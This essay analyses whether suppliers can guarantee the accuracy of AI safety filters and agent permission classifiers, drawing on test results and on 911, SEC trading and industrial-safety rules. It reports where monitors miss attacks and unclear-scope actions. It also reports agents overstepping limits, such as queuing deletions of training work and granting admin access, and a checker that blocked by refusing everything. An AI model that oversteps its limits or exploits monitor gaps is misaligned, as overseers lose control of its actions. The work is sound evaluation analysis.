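Suppliers can promise uptime because both sides can count failed calls. Misses are harder to count because the filter returns the same verdict for a harmful request it misses as for a harmless one it correctly passes. The filter in the example passes 995,104 requests a month, 100 of them harmful, so an auditor who read a random sample of 10,000 passed requests would expect to find about one miss.

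People also disagree about what a miss is. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether an office assistant had permission to make each of 106 changes. There was no clear majority for yes or no on 28 of them. The tasks contained deliberate traps, so ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge. But a promise to be right 99% of the time means little if the judges can't settle a quarter of the cases. Annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) also disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. The paper added a third label, "sensitive", for items without a clear majority.

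Finally, traffic changes. The bank may open its chatbot to teenagers or launch it in another country. Attackers also look for wording that the filter misses and then reuse it, so some of the filter's failures, unlike server breakdowns, are caused deliberately.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Each month, the filter in the worked example blocks 900 harmful requests. It also blocks 3,996 of the 999,000 harmless ones (0.4%), so only about 18% of its 4,896 blocks are correct.

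With a base rate *p*, a miss rate *m* and a false-block rate *f*, the share of blocks that are correct is:

*p × (1 − m) ÷ [p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f]*

The same filter would be right in 69% of its blocks if 1% of requests were harmful instead of 0.1%, and in 2% if only 0.01% were. *StepShield* (2026) includes the same calculation for a monitor that catches 95.4% of misbehaving agents and wrongly flags 5.6% of the others. In a test set where 8.1% of agents misbehaved, about 60% of its alerts were correct. If 0.1% of agents misbehaved, fewer than 2% would be. A supplier can't sensibly promise what share of blocks will be correct, because that depends on who the bank's customers are.

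The false-block rate also depends on the customers. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for one detector that looks for agents following an attacker's instructions. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, 11.7% of its alerts were correct if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all difficult. A bank whose customers often ask how card fraud works would probably see more false blocks than a shoe shop with the same filter.

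A filter can be worth buying even if only a low share of its blocks are correct. Using the costs invented for the bank in the decision rule, 3,996 wrongful refusals at 60 cents each cost about $2,400 a month, while stopping 900 harmful requests at $640 each saves $576,000. The share matters more if a block has further consequences. If the bank closed an account after a single block, more than four in five of the closed accounts could belong to innocent customers.

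### Auto mode's many miss rates

A single component's miss rate can vary widely between test sets. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests of auto mode, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Its false-block rate was 0.4%.

The 52 actions are a small sample, so the 17% miss rate is imprecise. It represents about nine misses, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

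For the synthetic leaks, the interval runs from about 4% to 7%. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and the classifier seems to be better at spotting leaks than overreach. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Attempts to leak data presumably come with less that looks like consent.

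In Anthropic's test, human testers caught only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A supplier could therefore make a firmer promise about a classifier than about a team of human reviewers. But Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, which probably helped the classifier.

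When it published that comparison in August 2026, Anthropic also reported a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, of 72 scenarios in which a web page or other source contained an attempt to hijack the agent. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. This result reveals little about the classifier's accuracy, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop.

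Independent researchers found much higher miss rates with vaguer requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that left the limits of the task unclear, such as which files it could delete. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits. Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. Of the 160 it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of work they tested and don't see the two results as contradictory.

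*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three products on the same 128 requests. Claude Code's checker missed 54% of the actions that exceeded the limits, Qwen Code's missed 80%, and the checker in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, missed 93%. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

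The checkers' mistakes were understandable, because in 132 of the 143 forbidden actions the agent had broken a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked for old experiment files to be deleted. The official answer allowed the agent to delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't say so. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code missed 8% of the forbidden ones, Qwen Code 20% and Codex between 20% and 26%. False blocks also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code.

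| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overreach | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits not stated | 24 | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | 24 | 8% |

Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, but the last two rows use the same version and the same 24 actions. The miss rate therefore depends partly on the information the customer gives the component. A supplier could reasonably promise a lower rate to customers who write down what their agents may access or change.

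The miss rate also varies by chance. When Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code's checker on the 24 actions three times without stating the limits, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. A single test run could therefore put its miss rate as low as 42% or as high as 67%.

Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as Claude Code's checker cut misses from 10 to one, but only because the model refused to answer any of the 197 questions that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. A supplier that promised only a low miss rate could therefore have kept its promise with a checker that answered none of its second-stage questions.

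### Other languages and unfamiliar prompts

Filters for chat messages vary just as much. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of them on 1,341 messages in each of four languages used in Singapore: Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, a local form of English. They scored each filter from 0 to 100 on F1, which combines the share of harmful messages caught with the share of flags that are correct. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.5 in Singlish, 18.5 in Malay and 0.6 in both Chinese and Tamil. The researchers used default settings, which may not support Chinese or Tamil. Qwen3Guard, an open model from Alibaba, had the highest average across the four languages, at 82.3. Google's Model Armor averaged 69.5, Azure AI Content Safety 66.2 and OpenAI's moderation service 51.1.

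The comparison isn't quite fair to some vendors, because about a fifth of the messages came from an automated search for errors in five filters, including those of AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Google's. F1 is also a poor measure to put in a contract. More than three-quarters of the messages were harmful, so a filter that flagged every message would have scored about 87, higher than any real filter's average in the test.

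Tasawong and colleagues compared how well filters worked in English and in seven Southeast Asian languages, using a score that covers every possible blocking threshold. On general prompts, OpenAI's filter fell from 88.0 in English to 78.3 in the other languages, and Microsoft's fell from 80.0 to 74.5. The filters did much worse on requests for content that might break local norms, even in English, where Microsoft's scored 37.6. Some of that drop may be because this score tends to be lower when fewer of the test items are harmful. Microsoft tells customers to do their own testing, even in the eight languages it trained its filters on.

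Unfamiliar prompts can be as hard for filters as unfamiliar languages. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open filters on published prompts and on new ones written for the study. A version of Qwen3Guard had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that some filters had seen the published prompts in training, though the study can't prove it. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 was steadier, falling only from 56.2% to 49.7%, but its accuracy was too low on both sets to be much use.

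Some of this gap may come from disagreement over labels. One of Young's new prompts asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many people would consider harmless. Such disagreement doesn't as easily explain why two of the filters answered harmful prompts instead of filtering them, in 11% and 14% of their responses.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even steeper fall. A widely used detector's F1 score was perfect on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on prompts from JailbreakBench, a published collection. Young had counted JailbreakBench as familiar material, but whether a prompt is familiar depends on what each filter's developer trained it on. Buyers usually can't find that out, so they need a test that the supplier hasn't seen.

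The test should also hold one error rate fixed, because models with similar F1 scores can perform very differently when it is. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a report by the developers of the filter of that name, compares the filter with other models. On harmful requests, the filter and a DeepSeek model had almost the same F1 scores, 88.8 and 88.5. But when the developers set each model to flag at most 5% of harmless requests, the filter caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%. Even 5% would be far too high for the bank, which would turn away about 50,000 harmless requests a month.

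### What email filters promise

Suppliers have promised accuracy before. *Forefront Online Protection SLA* (de Rooij, 2009) describes a Microsoft agreement that gave email-filtering customers service credits if the filter caught too little spam or blocked too much legitimate mail. For a later version of the service, Microsoft lists SLAs of more than 99% of spam caught, fewer than one false positive in 250,000 messages and 100% of known viruses blocked. Its product page calls the guarantees "financially-backed".

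One in 250,000 is 1,000 times stricter than the 0.4% in the worked example. At that rate, the bank's filter would wrongly block about four requests a month instead of 3,996.

Accuracy is harder to promise for an AI filter than for a virus filter. Microsoft's promise covers known viruses, which form a closed list, so Microsoft can check its promise against the list and owes nothing for a virus that nobody has identified. An AI supplier could make the same kind of promise about known jailbreaks, but attackers can reword a jailbreak in seconds.

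Missed spam also reaches someone who doesn't want it and can report it. A person who gets a harmful answer from a bank's chatbot has often asked for it, and won't complain to the bank that the filter should have blocked it. False blocks are easier to find in both cases, because the blocked person has a reason to object. An AI supplier could therefore more readily make a promise about false blocks on live traffic than about misses.

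### How large a test has to be

A promise about a filter's miss rate needs a test with known answers and enough cases to support the promised rate. If the filter's true miss rate is *q*, the chance that it blocks all of *n* independent harmful items is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives roughly 3 ÷ n. If a filter misses nothing in 300 cases, the buyer can be 95% confident that its miss rate on such cases is below about 1%.

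A few misses make the test much less convincing. With five misses, the upper limit is about 10.5 ÷ n.

| Miss rate to rule out | Harmful items needed, no misses | Harmful items needed, five misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 105 |
| 1% | 300 | 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,500 |

Harmful items are hard to collect. At a base rate of 0.1%, someone would have to read about 300,000 real requests to find 300 harmful ones. Testers can write their own, as Young did, but then they measure the filter's accuracy only on the attacks they thought of. Harmless items are easier to collect, and 750 of them without a false block would support a promise to wrongly block at most 0.4% of harmless requests.

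Repeating a test scenario adds much less information than testing a new one. Trajectory Labs recorded no successes in 720 attempts, which would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4% if every attempt had used a different scenario. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so a limit of about 4% is safer for new scenarios.

The supplier needs a margin too. If its filter's true miss rate is exactly 10% and it promises at most 10%, it will fail almost half of all tests by chance. If the true rate is 8%, it will fail about one in 12 tests that use 300 harmful items, and fewer than one in 100 that use 1,000. Larger tests let an honest supplier promise a rate closer to its filter's true miss rate.

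### Promises a supplier could keep

A supplier can promise a filter's result on a particular test and how it will respond when the filter changes or fails, but it can't responsibly promise a miss rate for whatever traffic the filter receives.

The most direct guarantee is a minimum score on a hidden test. The supplier might promise to block at least 90% of an agreed kind of harmful request while blocking no more than 0.5% of harmless ones. An independent tester would write the items, choose languages and topics that match the bank's customers, and have several people label each item. The tester should calculate a separate score for items on which the labellers disagree, because leaving them out would make the test easier than real traffic and including them in the main score would lead to disputes over the results.

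If the filter runs on the supplier's servers, the tester has to send the hidden test items there, and the supplier could save them and train on them. To reduce this risk, the tester could use an ordinary customer account, mix the items with normal traffic and retire some after each round. Apollo Research's second set of attacks on auto mode, which Anthropic never saw, was a hidden test.

A supplier could also promise that new versions won't be worse than old ones. The contract would have to name the test, because different tests can rank the versions differently. On Tasawong and colleagues' prompts, Meta's LlamaGuard 4 averaged 72.5 and the older 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 3 averaged 80.2. Chua and colleagues found the reverse, with LlamaGuard 4 ahead by 63.6 to 51.4.

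An improved average can also hide losses. Anthropic's changes to auto mode cut its miss rate across Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%, but on the hidden set the new version missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch about half of those and miss about 18 others that the old one had caught. Most customers would accept that trade, but one whose users repeatedly encountered those 18 would not. The promise should therefore cover each important category of attack as well as the total. It should also allow for random variation, since a model-based checker can change its verdict even when its version stays the same.

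Version pinning lets the customer keep the classifier it has tested until it chooses to upgrade. Without pinning, or at least notice of changes, a supplier can retune the classifier the day after a test and make the result obsolete. The drawback is that a pinned classifier isn't updated as attackers develop new methods. A supplier could offer urgent fixes, such as a list of new attack patterns, as a separate layer on top of the pinned version. Every verdict should carry a version number so that the customer can trace a mistake to the classifier that made it.

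The last promise is a deadline for dealing with reported misses. Microsoft lets users of its email filter report missed spam and wrongly blocked mail, and may adjust the filter after analysing those messages, according to *Anti-spam and anti-malware protection in Exchange Online Protection*. An AI supplier could add a time limit, perhaps two days to confirm a miss and two weeks to fix it. The tester should then check that the fix also catches rewordings of the missed input and hasn't raised the false-block rate.

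Some misses won't have a good fix. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to stop auto mode from misreading consent, but found that every change did more harm than good. A supplier should be able to meet the deadline by explaining why it is leaving a miss alone, so that the customer can add its own check. Otherwise the supplier would have to either break its promise or make the filter worse for everyone.

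Notice and deadlines are the easiest of these promises to keep, because they depend on the supplier's conduct and not on how inventive attackers are. They are also the weakest, since a supplier could meet both with a poor filter. The hidden test is worth the extra expense when a miss could do serious harm.

### Conformal risk control

Some researchers are trying to offer a mathematical guarantee instead. *Conformal risk control* is a method for setting a classifier's threshold so that its expected error stays below a chosen level. It uses the classifier's scores and requires no knowledge of how the classifier works.

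Suppose the bank's filter gives each prompt a harm score from 0 to 1 and blocks any prompt that scores at or above a threshold. The bank wants an expected miss rate of at most 10%.

1. It collects 19 harmful prompts like those it expects to receive. These are the calibration data.
2. It runs the filter on them and sorts the scores. The lowest three are 0.12, 0.31 and 0.44.
3. For each possible threshold, it counts the prompts that would get through, *k*. It then calculates (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration prompts. The extra 1 on top treats the next, unseen prompt as a miss, to be cautious.
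4. It picks the highest threshold that keeps the result at or below 10%. With n = 19, one miss gives 2 ÷ 20, or 10%, and two misses give 15%. The threshold is therefore 0.31, which lets through only the prompt that scored 0.12.

The guarantee assumes that the next harmful prompt is of the same kind as the first 19. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The prompt gets through only if its score is one of the lowest two, and the probability of that is 2 in 20.

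This guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, and the bank has only one. With 19 prompts, the threshold's true miss rate has about a 42% chance of being above 10% and about an 8% chance of being above 20%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a stricter version that keeps the error below the limit with a chosen probability. For 95% confidence in a 10% limit, the bank could use 29 calibration prompts and set the threshold at their lowest score. The rule of 3 ÷ n, used earlier to judge a threshold, gives roughly the same number of prompts.

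The method also limits only the error it is set to limit. If 2% of harmless prompts scored 0.31 or more, the bank would wrongly block about 20,000 requests a month.

Researchers have begun to apply conformal methods to guardrails. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes a system that checks a reply claim by claim as the model writes it. If a claim is unsafe, the system goes back and generates another, and conformal methods put an upper limit on the risk in the finished reply. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) covers agents' calls to outside tools, and sets a separate threshold for each type of field in a call. With a single limit for the whole call, a system could meet the limit on average while allowing high risk in dangerous fields, as long as the risk in harmless fields was very low. Separate limits prevent this, but each needs its own calibration data, so the system groups some high-risk types together.

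All of this depends on future prompts resembling the calibration data. The technical condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the old and new items carries no information. Attackers deliberately break this condition. Suppose 30% of next month's harmful prompts use a new disguise that gets 60% of them below the threshold, while the filter still misses 10% of the rest. The overall miss rate will be 25%, even though the bank calculated everything correctly. The guarantee covers the share of harmful prompts that get through, so a rise in their number alone wouldn't break it, but the bank would have more misses to deal with.

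*Taming Variability* (2025) applies conformal risk control to language models in general and leaves relaxing the exchangeability condition to future work. In the meantime, a supplier could promise to recalibrate on freshly labelled prompts every month, or sooner if a new attack appears. The guarantee would then cover traffic like last month's, and the contract should state this.

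## Whether safety components resemble core infrastructure

A supplier that could keep a promise about its filter may still have no reason to make one. One argument for requiring such promises compares safety components with core infrastructure, such as the emergency phone network:

1. Many products depend on a few shared safety components.
2. Failures of these components harm people who have no contract with the supplier.
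3. Those people can't protect themselves.
4. Other services with these three features carry enforceable guarantees.
5. Safety components should therefore carry enforceable guarantees too.

The first three premises are true of some AI products but not others. The fourth is true only if a duty to take sensible precautions counts as a guarantee, because the American rules for emergency calls and stock trading don't set a maximum failure rate.

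### How many products share a filter

Several companies build on the same filters. For example, MuleSoft, Kong, LiteLLM and Redpanda all offer ways to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. A filter that comes with a model probably reaches more products than one sold separately, because customers get it by default. Claude Code's auto mode is spreading this way. In August 2026, Anthropic planned to make it the default within about a month for users on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

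Other evidence suggests that buyers have plenty of choice. Chua and colleagues compared 13 filters, Young tested 10 open ones, and GOV.UK Chat's developers wrote their own. MuleSoft's gateway works with both Amazon's filter and Microsoft's, so a customer could probably switch between them without rewriting its chatbot.

These examples don't show how much traffic each filter checks, so the first premise is plausible but unproven. Concentration is clearer in the US emergency call network. One company that collects 911 calls from phone providers claims to serve over 30% of the US population, according to *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026), an order from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator.

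Sharing a filter doesn't by itself increase the harm from outages. Suppose 500 companies run chatbots like the one in the worked example, and all of them fail open. If each company used a different filter that was available 99.9% of the time, about 500 harmful requests a month would go unchecked, at scattered times. If they all shared one such filter, the expected total would be the same, but all 500 requests could arrive during the same 43 minutes of downtime. Sharing is more worrying when the filter gives wrong verdicts, since an attacker who found a way past it could use the same method on every chatbot. But sharing also makes a guarantee cheaper, because one test of the filter would serve 500 customers.

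### Who is harmed and who can avoid it

When a safety component fails, the customer often suffers most. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of chips. In another, an agent tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing records and the agent tried to grant full administrative control. Anthropic and its staff would have borne most of the damage each time. Examples from internal use naturally show mostly harm to the customer, and a public chatbot could do more harm to strangers.

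A filter outage is also less dangerous, on average, than an outage of an emergency line. Anyone who needs an ambulance while 911 is down is at risk immediately. In the worked example, only one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the model may refuse it even when the filter is down. The second premise is much stronger for a model able to help with biological weapons, because one harmful answer could affect thousands of people who have never used the product.

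How well people can protect themselves depends on who they are. A bank can test its chatbot's filter, buy a backup and choose how the chatbot fails. Its customers can go elsewhere, but they can't see whether the filter is working. Strangers defrauded with the chatbot's help can do nothing in advance. They also depend on users who may loosen their own safeguards. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, although auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules.

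The third premise is therefore strongest for outsiders, who would receive nothing under an ordinary SLA.

### Emergency calls

The FCC first set reliability rules for 911 networks in 2013, after a windstorm left millions of Americans without the service, some of them for days. Its investigators concluded that phone companies could have avoided or reduced most of the disruption by following existing best practices.

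Companies that route or deliver 911 calls must now take "reasonable measures" to keep the service reliable. The FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026) explains that a company normally meets this duty by certifying that it follows three benchmarks. For internet-based networks, these are:

- alternative routes that take over automatically if one fails
- continuous power, with automatic switchover to backup equipment in another location
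- alarms in several places that detect a disruption.

A company can use other measures instead, but the FCC then decides whether they are good enough. If a company seems to be falling short, the head of the FCC's public safety bureau can send it a notice, wait 30 days for a reply and then order specific repairs.

The benchmarks contain no uptime percentage. FCC chairman Carr (2026) said in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that "Calls to 911 should always go through". But a company's legal duty is to build and run its network sensibly, and it can meet that duty and still lose calls.

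In June 2026, the FCC extended its 2013 rules to more of the companies between the caller's phone provider and the emergency network. Major outages had often begun in parts of the system that the 2013 rules didn't cover, and a single cut cable had caused some of them. New York's utility regulator reported that these outages took much longer to identify because the rules didn't cover the networks involved. Several of the new categories apply to any facility that serves two or more phone providers. Nearly every commercial AI filter would count as shared by that test, so the infrastructure argument may hold even if the market isn't highly concentrated. Companies won't have to file their first certifications under the new rules until 18 months after a further notice, so it is too early to know whether the extension prevents outages.

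For an AI filter, the equivalent of a 911 network's duties would be a backup classifier on separate servers, automatic switchover, and monitoring that doesn't depend on the filter itself. These would increase the share of traffic that gets screened but wouldn't reduce wrong verdicts, because a 911 network's duties cover delivering every call, not judging whether the emergency is real.

### Checks on trades before they reach the market

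A rule for American stock trading is a closer match because it concerns checks on individual actions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for broker-dealers (firms that trade for clients or themselves) with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. Under the text reprinted in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, these firms need controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with implausible prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. They also need controls designed to block any order that hasn't met the legal requirements for entry. A firm that sent orders through whenever its checks were down would struggle to comply, so in practice the rule pushes firms towards failing closed.

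The reasons for the rule would apply equally to AI agents. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that errors in automated trading can multiply rapidly and spread from one firm to the whole market. The checks therefore cover every order, including those a person types in. A firm may rely on manual checks only if no electronic system is involved in carrying out the trade.

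The duty falls on the firm that sends the order, even if it bought its checking software from someone else. The firm has to investigate whether the software works and can't simply accept the vendor's assurances. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. Although the rule doesn't regulate vendors directly, it gives them a commercial reason to supply evidence that their software works.

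The firm must also have "direct and exclusive control" of its checks, including the sole ability to adjust them in real time. Many hosted AI filters would probably fail this test. A bank that uses Microsoft's filters, for instance, doesn't have exclusive control, because Microsoft can retune them. Version pinning would bring the bank closer to meeting the requirement.

The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to do their job, without setting a maximum error rate. The standard can be this general partly because many of the checks are simple. An order is either above a credit limit or it isn't, while people can disagree about whether a message is harmful. But choosing the credit limit takes judgment, and the SEC's staff expect a firm to be able to show why it chose that figure, how the figure limits its exposure and how it keeps the figure up to date. A bank could document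 its filter's blocking threshold in the same way.

### Ratings for industrial protection systems

Industrial safety engineers use failure rates. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as one that opens a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. For a function that is rarely needed, the level depends on its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it won't work when it is needed. SIL 1 covers probabilities of at least 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10.

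The *risk reduction factor* is 1 divided by this probability. The IEC (2022), which publishes the standard, gives the example of a machine that would kill someone about once every 10 years without protection. A function with a risk reduction factor of 80 would cut that to about once every 800 years.

An AI filter's miss rate resembles a probability of failure on demand, with each harmful request as a demand.

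| Check | Failure rate | Risk reduction factor | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers, dangerous commands | 86.4% | 1.2 | Below SIL 1 |
| Auto mode, real overreach | 17% | 5.9 | Below SIL 1 |
| Filter in the worked example | 10% | 10 | Just below SIL 1 |
| Auto mode, synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 17.5 | SIL 1 |
| Best possible SIL 1 function | 1% | 100 | Top of SIL 1 |

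The 17% is imprecise, and the lower end of its confidence interval, about 9%, would narrowly qualify for SIL 1. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that a human operator in a well-designed plant typically fails to respond correctly one time in ten. The filter in the worked example is about as reliable as that operator. Anthropic's testers did far worse, but they didn't know which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

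The comparison is imperfect, first because the systems have to act at very different rates. HSE describes a low-demand function as one needed no more than once a year, while the filter in the worked example faces 1,000 harmful requests a month. Engineers measure functions needed that often by dangerous failures per hour. The filter's 100 misses a month come to about 0.14 an hour, roughly 14,000 times the limit of 0.00001 an hour at which HSE starts to treat a continuously operating control system as safety-related. That makes the filter look much worse than it is, because most misses don't injure anyone. The hourly rate also rises with traffic, so the same filter would score worse on a busier chatbot.

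The meaning of harm differs too. Functional safety, the field that IEC 61508 belongs to, covers injury, ill health, and damage to property or the environment. An insult or political rhetoric may break a chatbot's rules without causing any of these. A request for help with a poison fits this meaning of harm much better.

The causes of failure also differ. A valve may stick at random, and engineers can estimate how often from the records of similar valves. A classifier that misses one disguised request will probably miss similar ones. Industrial engineers call such repeatable faults *systematic failures* and rely mainly on careful design and change control to prevent them, because past breakdown rates are little help in predicting them.

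Standards bodies are cautious about applying these methods to AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, warns that the performance of machine-learning functions is difficult to guarantee. Mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. The report also warns that continually improving a model undermines earlier testing, because the model's behaviour drifts from what the testers verified. It covers one remedy in which a separate supervising function keeps an AI system within fixed limits, and the bans that users write for Claude Code are a simple version of this.

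This position is changing. A draft third edition of IEC 61508, listed by BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI software into classes. The standard would apply directly to class I, which is for software that existing safety methods can handle. It would apply to class II only alongside extra requirements in a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A filter built on a large language model is unlikely to be in class I.

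HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* covers functions with a risk reduction factor of ten or less. Even for these low-rated functions, the regulator expects operators to have competent staff, an unambiguous specification, regular tests for hidden faults, control over changes and, where practicable, independence from the system that the function protects. An AI supplier could meet all of these expectations without promising a particular miss rate.

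| Rules | Who owes the duty | Main requirement | Maximum failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 911 reliability rules | Companies that route or deliver calls | Reasonable measures, such as backups and monitoring | None |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | The firm that sends the order | Controls on every order before it reaches the market | None |
| IEC 61508 | Usually the plant's operator, where a regulator expects it to follow the standard | A safety function reliable enough for the risk | Set by the SIL |

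The three regimes thus only partly support the fourth premise. They are good precedents for requiring backups, checks before actions, regular reviews and a named responsible person, but poor ones for making a supplier guarantee a miss rate on live traffic. They also can't show that every service with the first three features carries a guarantee, since they include only services that regulators chose to cover.

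### Objections to guarantees

A guarantee could make customers careless. A bank that reads "misses no more than 10%" might remove its output check, or never ask what kinds of request the supplier tested. People stop paying attention to checks that rarely find a problem, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. But customers already rely on filters that come with no guarantee, and with a promise tied to a named test, they at least know what the supplier has measured. The SEC's approach also helps, because a firm that has to investigate its own tools can't rely on the vendor's figure alone. The objection is strongest against a simple "guaranteed safe" label, which would be worse than no guarantee.

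Suppliers may also promise only what is easy to measure, as they have with uptime. Industrial experience suggests that this would leave out the most important faults. IEC cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which 44% of the failures came mainly from a poor specification and another 20% from changes made after the system entered service. The AI equivalents would be a filter whose designers never considered a type of fraud and an update that weakened a working filter, neither of which would affect uptime. A buyer can't easily attach a percentage to a specification, but it can demand to see one and require a test after every update. The objection is therefore a better argument for choosing the promises carefully than for having none.

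A safety component is also only one of several layers, and users depend on the whole product. IEC 61508 supports this objection because a SIL applies to a complete safety function, from sensor to valve, rather than to one part. According to HSE, a SIL quoted for a part is useful but doesn't remove the need to check the whole function. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, together they miss 1% if their failures are independent and 10% if they always miss the same requests.

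In the Jev experiment, the filter and the model seem to have failed nearly independently. The filter missed 22 harmful prompts (3.1%), and the model alone answered 73% of harmful prompts, so independent failures would have led to about 16 harmful answers. There were 17. With so few misses, though, chance could have hidden a real connection between the failures.

HSE recommends making layers independent by using different technology, software or manufacturers. Anthropic tries to separate its layers by giving them different information. One component scans web pages and files for hidden instructions before the agent reads them. The classifier that approves actions does not receive that material or the agent's explanations, so neither can influence its decisions. But Anthropic makes both components and the agent, and related models may miss the same problems.

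It is therefore better to rate the whole product, but only the business that assembles it can do that. The business needs reliable figures for each part. If the bank's supplier promises nothing about the filter, the bank has to test every layer itself.

Guarantees could also favour large suppliers. A hidden test with 2,000 items that cost $20 each to write and label would cost $40,000, which is $8 per customer for a supplier with 5,000 customers and $2,000 per customer for one with 20. If small suppliers left the market, more products would depend on the same few filters, which is the problem in the argument's first premise. Suppliers could share the cost of a common test, and regulators could limit the paperwork, as the FCC did when it replaced annual certifications with a single filing that companies update after major changes and stopped asking for detailed data on thousands of individual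 sites. Neither step would help a small supplier pay for a large loss, so the objection is strongest against unlimited financial liability.

Some filters have no supplier to guarantee their service. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Qwen3Guard and run it without a service contract. One answer is the SEC's rule, which makes the firm that uses a tool responsible for checking that it works, whatever the tool cost. A bank that runs an open-weight filter on its own servers could also show exclusive control more easily, since nobody else can change the model. But it would have to do more of the testing itself or pay another company to do it, which may be too expensive for a small business.

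### Disclosure, contract or legal duty

The infrastructure argument could support three different conclusions, and they need different amounts of evidence.

*Disclosure* is the easiest requirement to justify. Suppliers would have to publish test results, the share of traffic they screen and how their filters fail. The case for disclosure depends only on customers and the public being unable to see these things for themselves, which is true of most filters even if hundreds of suppliers share the market. The main danger is that attackers would read the results too. The FCC presumes that companies' descriptions of their networks are confidential, but state 911 authorities can obtain copies of the filings within 14 days under a confidentiality agreement. An AI supplier could similarly publish its miss rates but show examples of missed attacks only to customers and independent testers.

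A *contractual promise* mainly protects the bank. The best argument for one is that the supplier knows more about the filter than the bank does and can fix it more cheaply. Harm to strangers is a reason for one only if the bank is legally liable to them, because the supplier would compensate the bank and not the strangers. A liable bank would want the promise to cover its own risk. A large bank may be able to negotiate one without a regulator's help.

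A *legal duty* is justified only if the second and third premises are true, because it restricts companies that might otherwise agree on cheaper terms, and it could delay new safety features. The case for such a duty is good where a failure could seriously hurt people who never chose the product, but poor for a shop's chatbot. For agents that make payments or change other people's records, the SEC's rule is the better model. A similar rule would require the business running the agent to check each action before it is carried out, justify its threshold and review the results every year. The supplier of a filter that many such businesses share could also owe duties like those for 911 networks, including tested backups and independent monitoring. A regulator could enforce either set of duties without writing a miss rate into law.

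## What regulators require and could require

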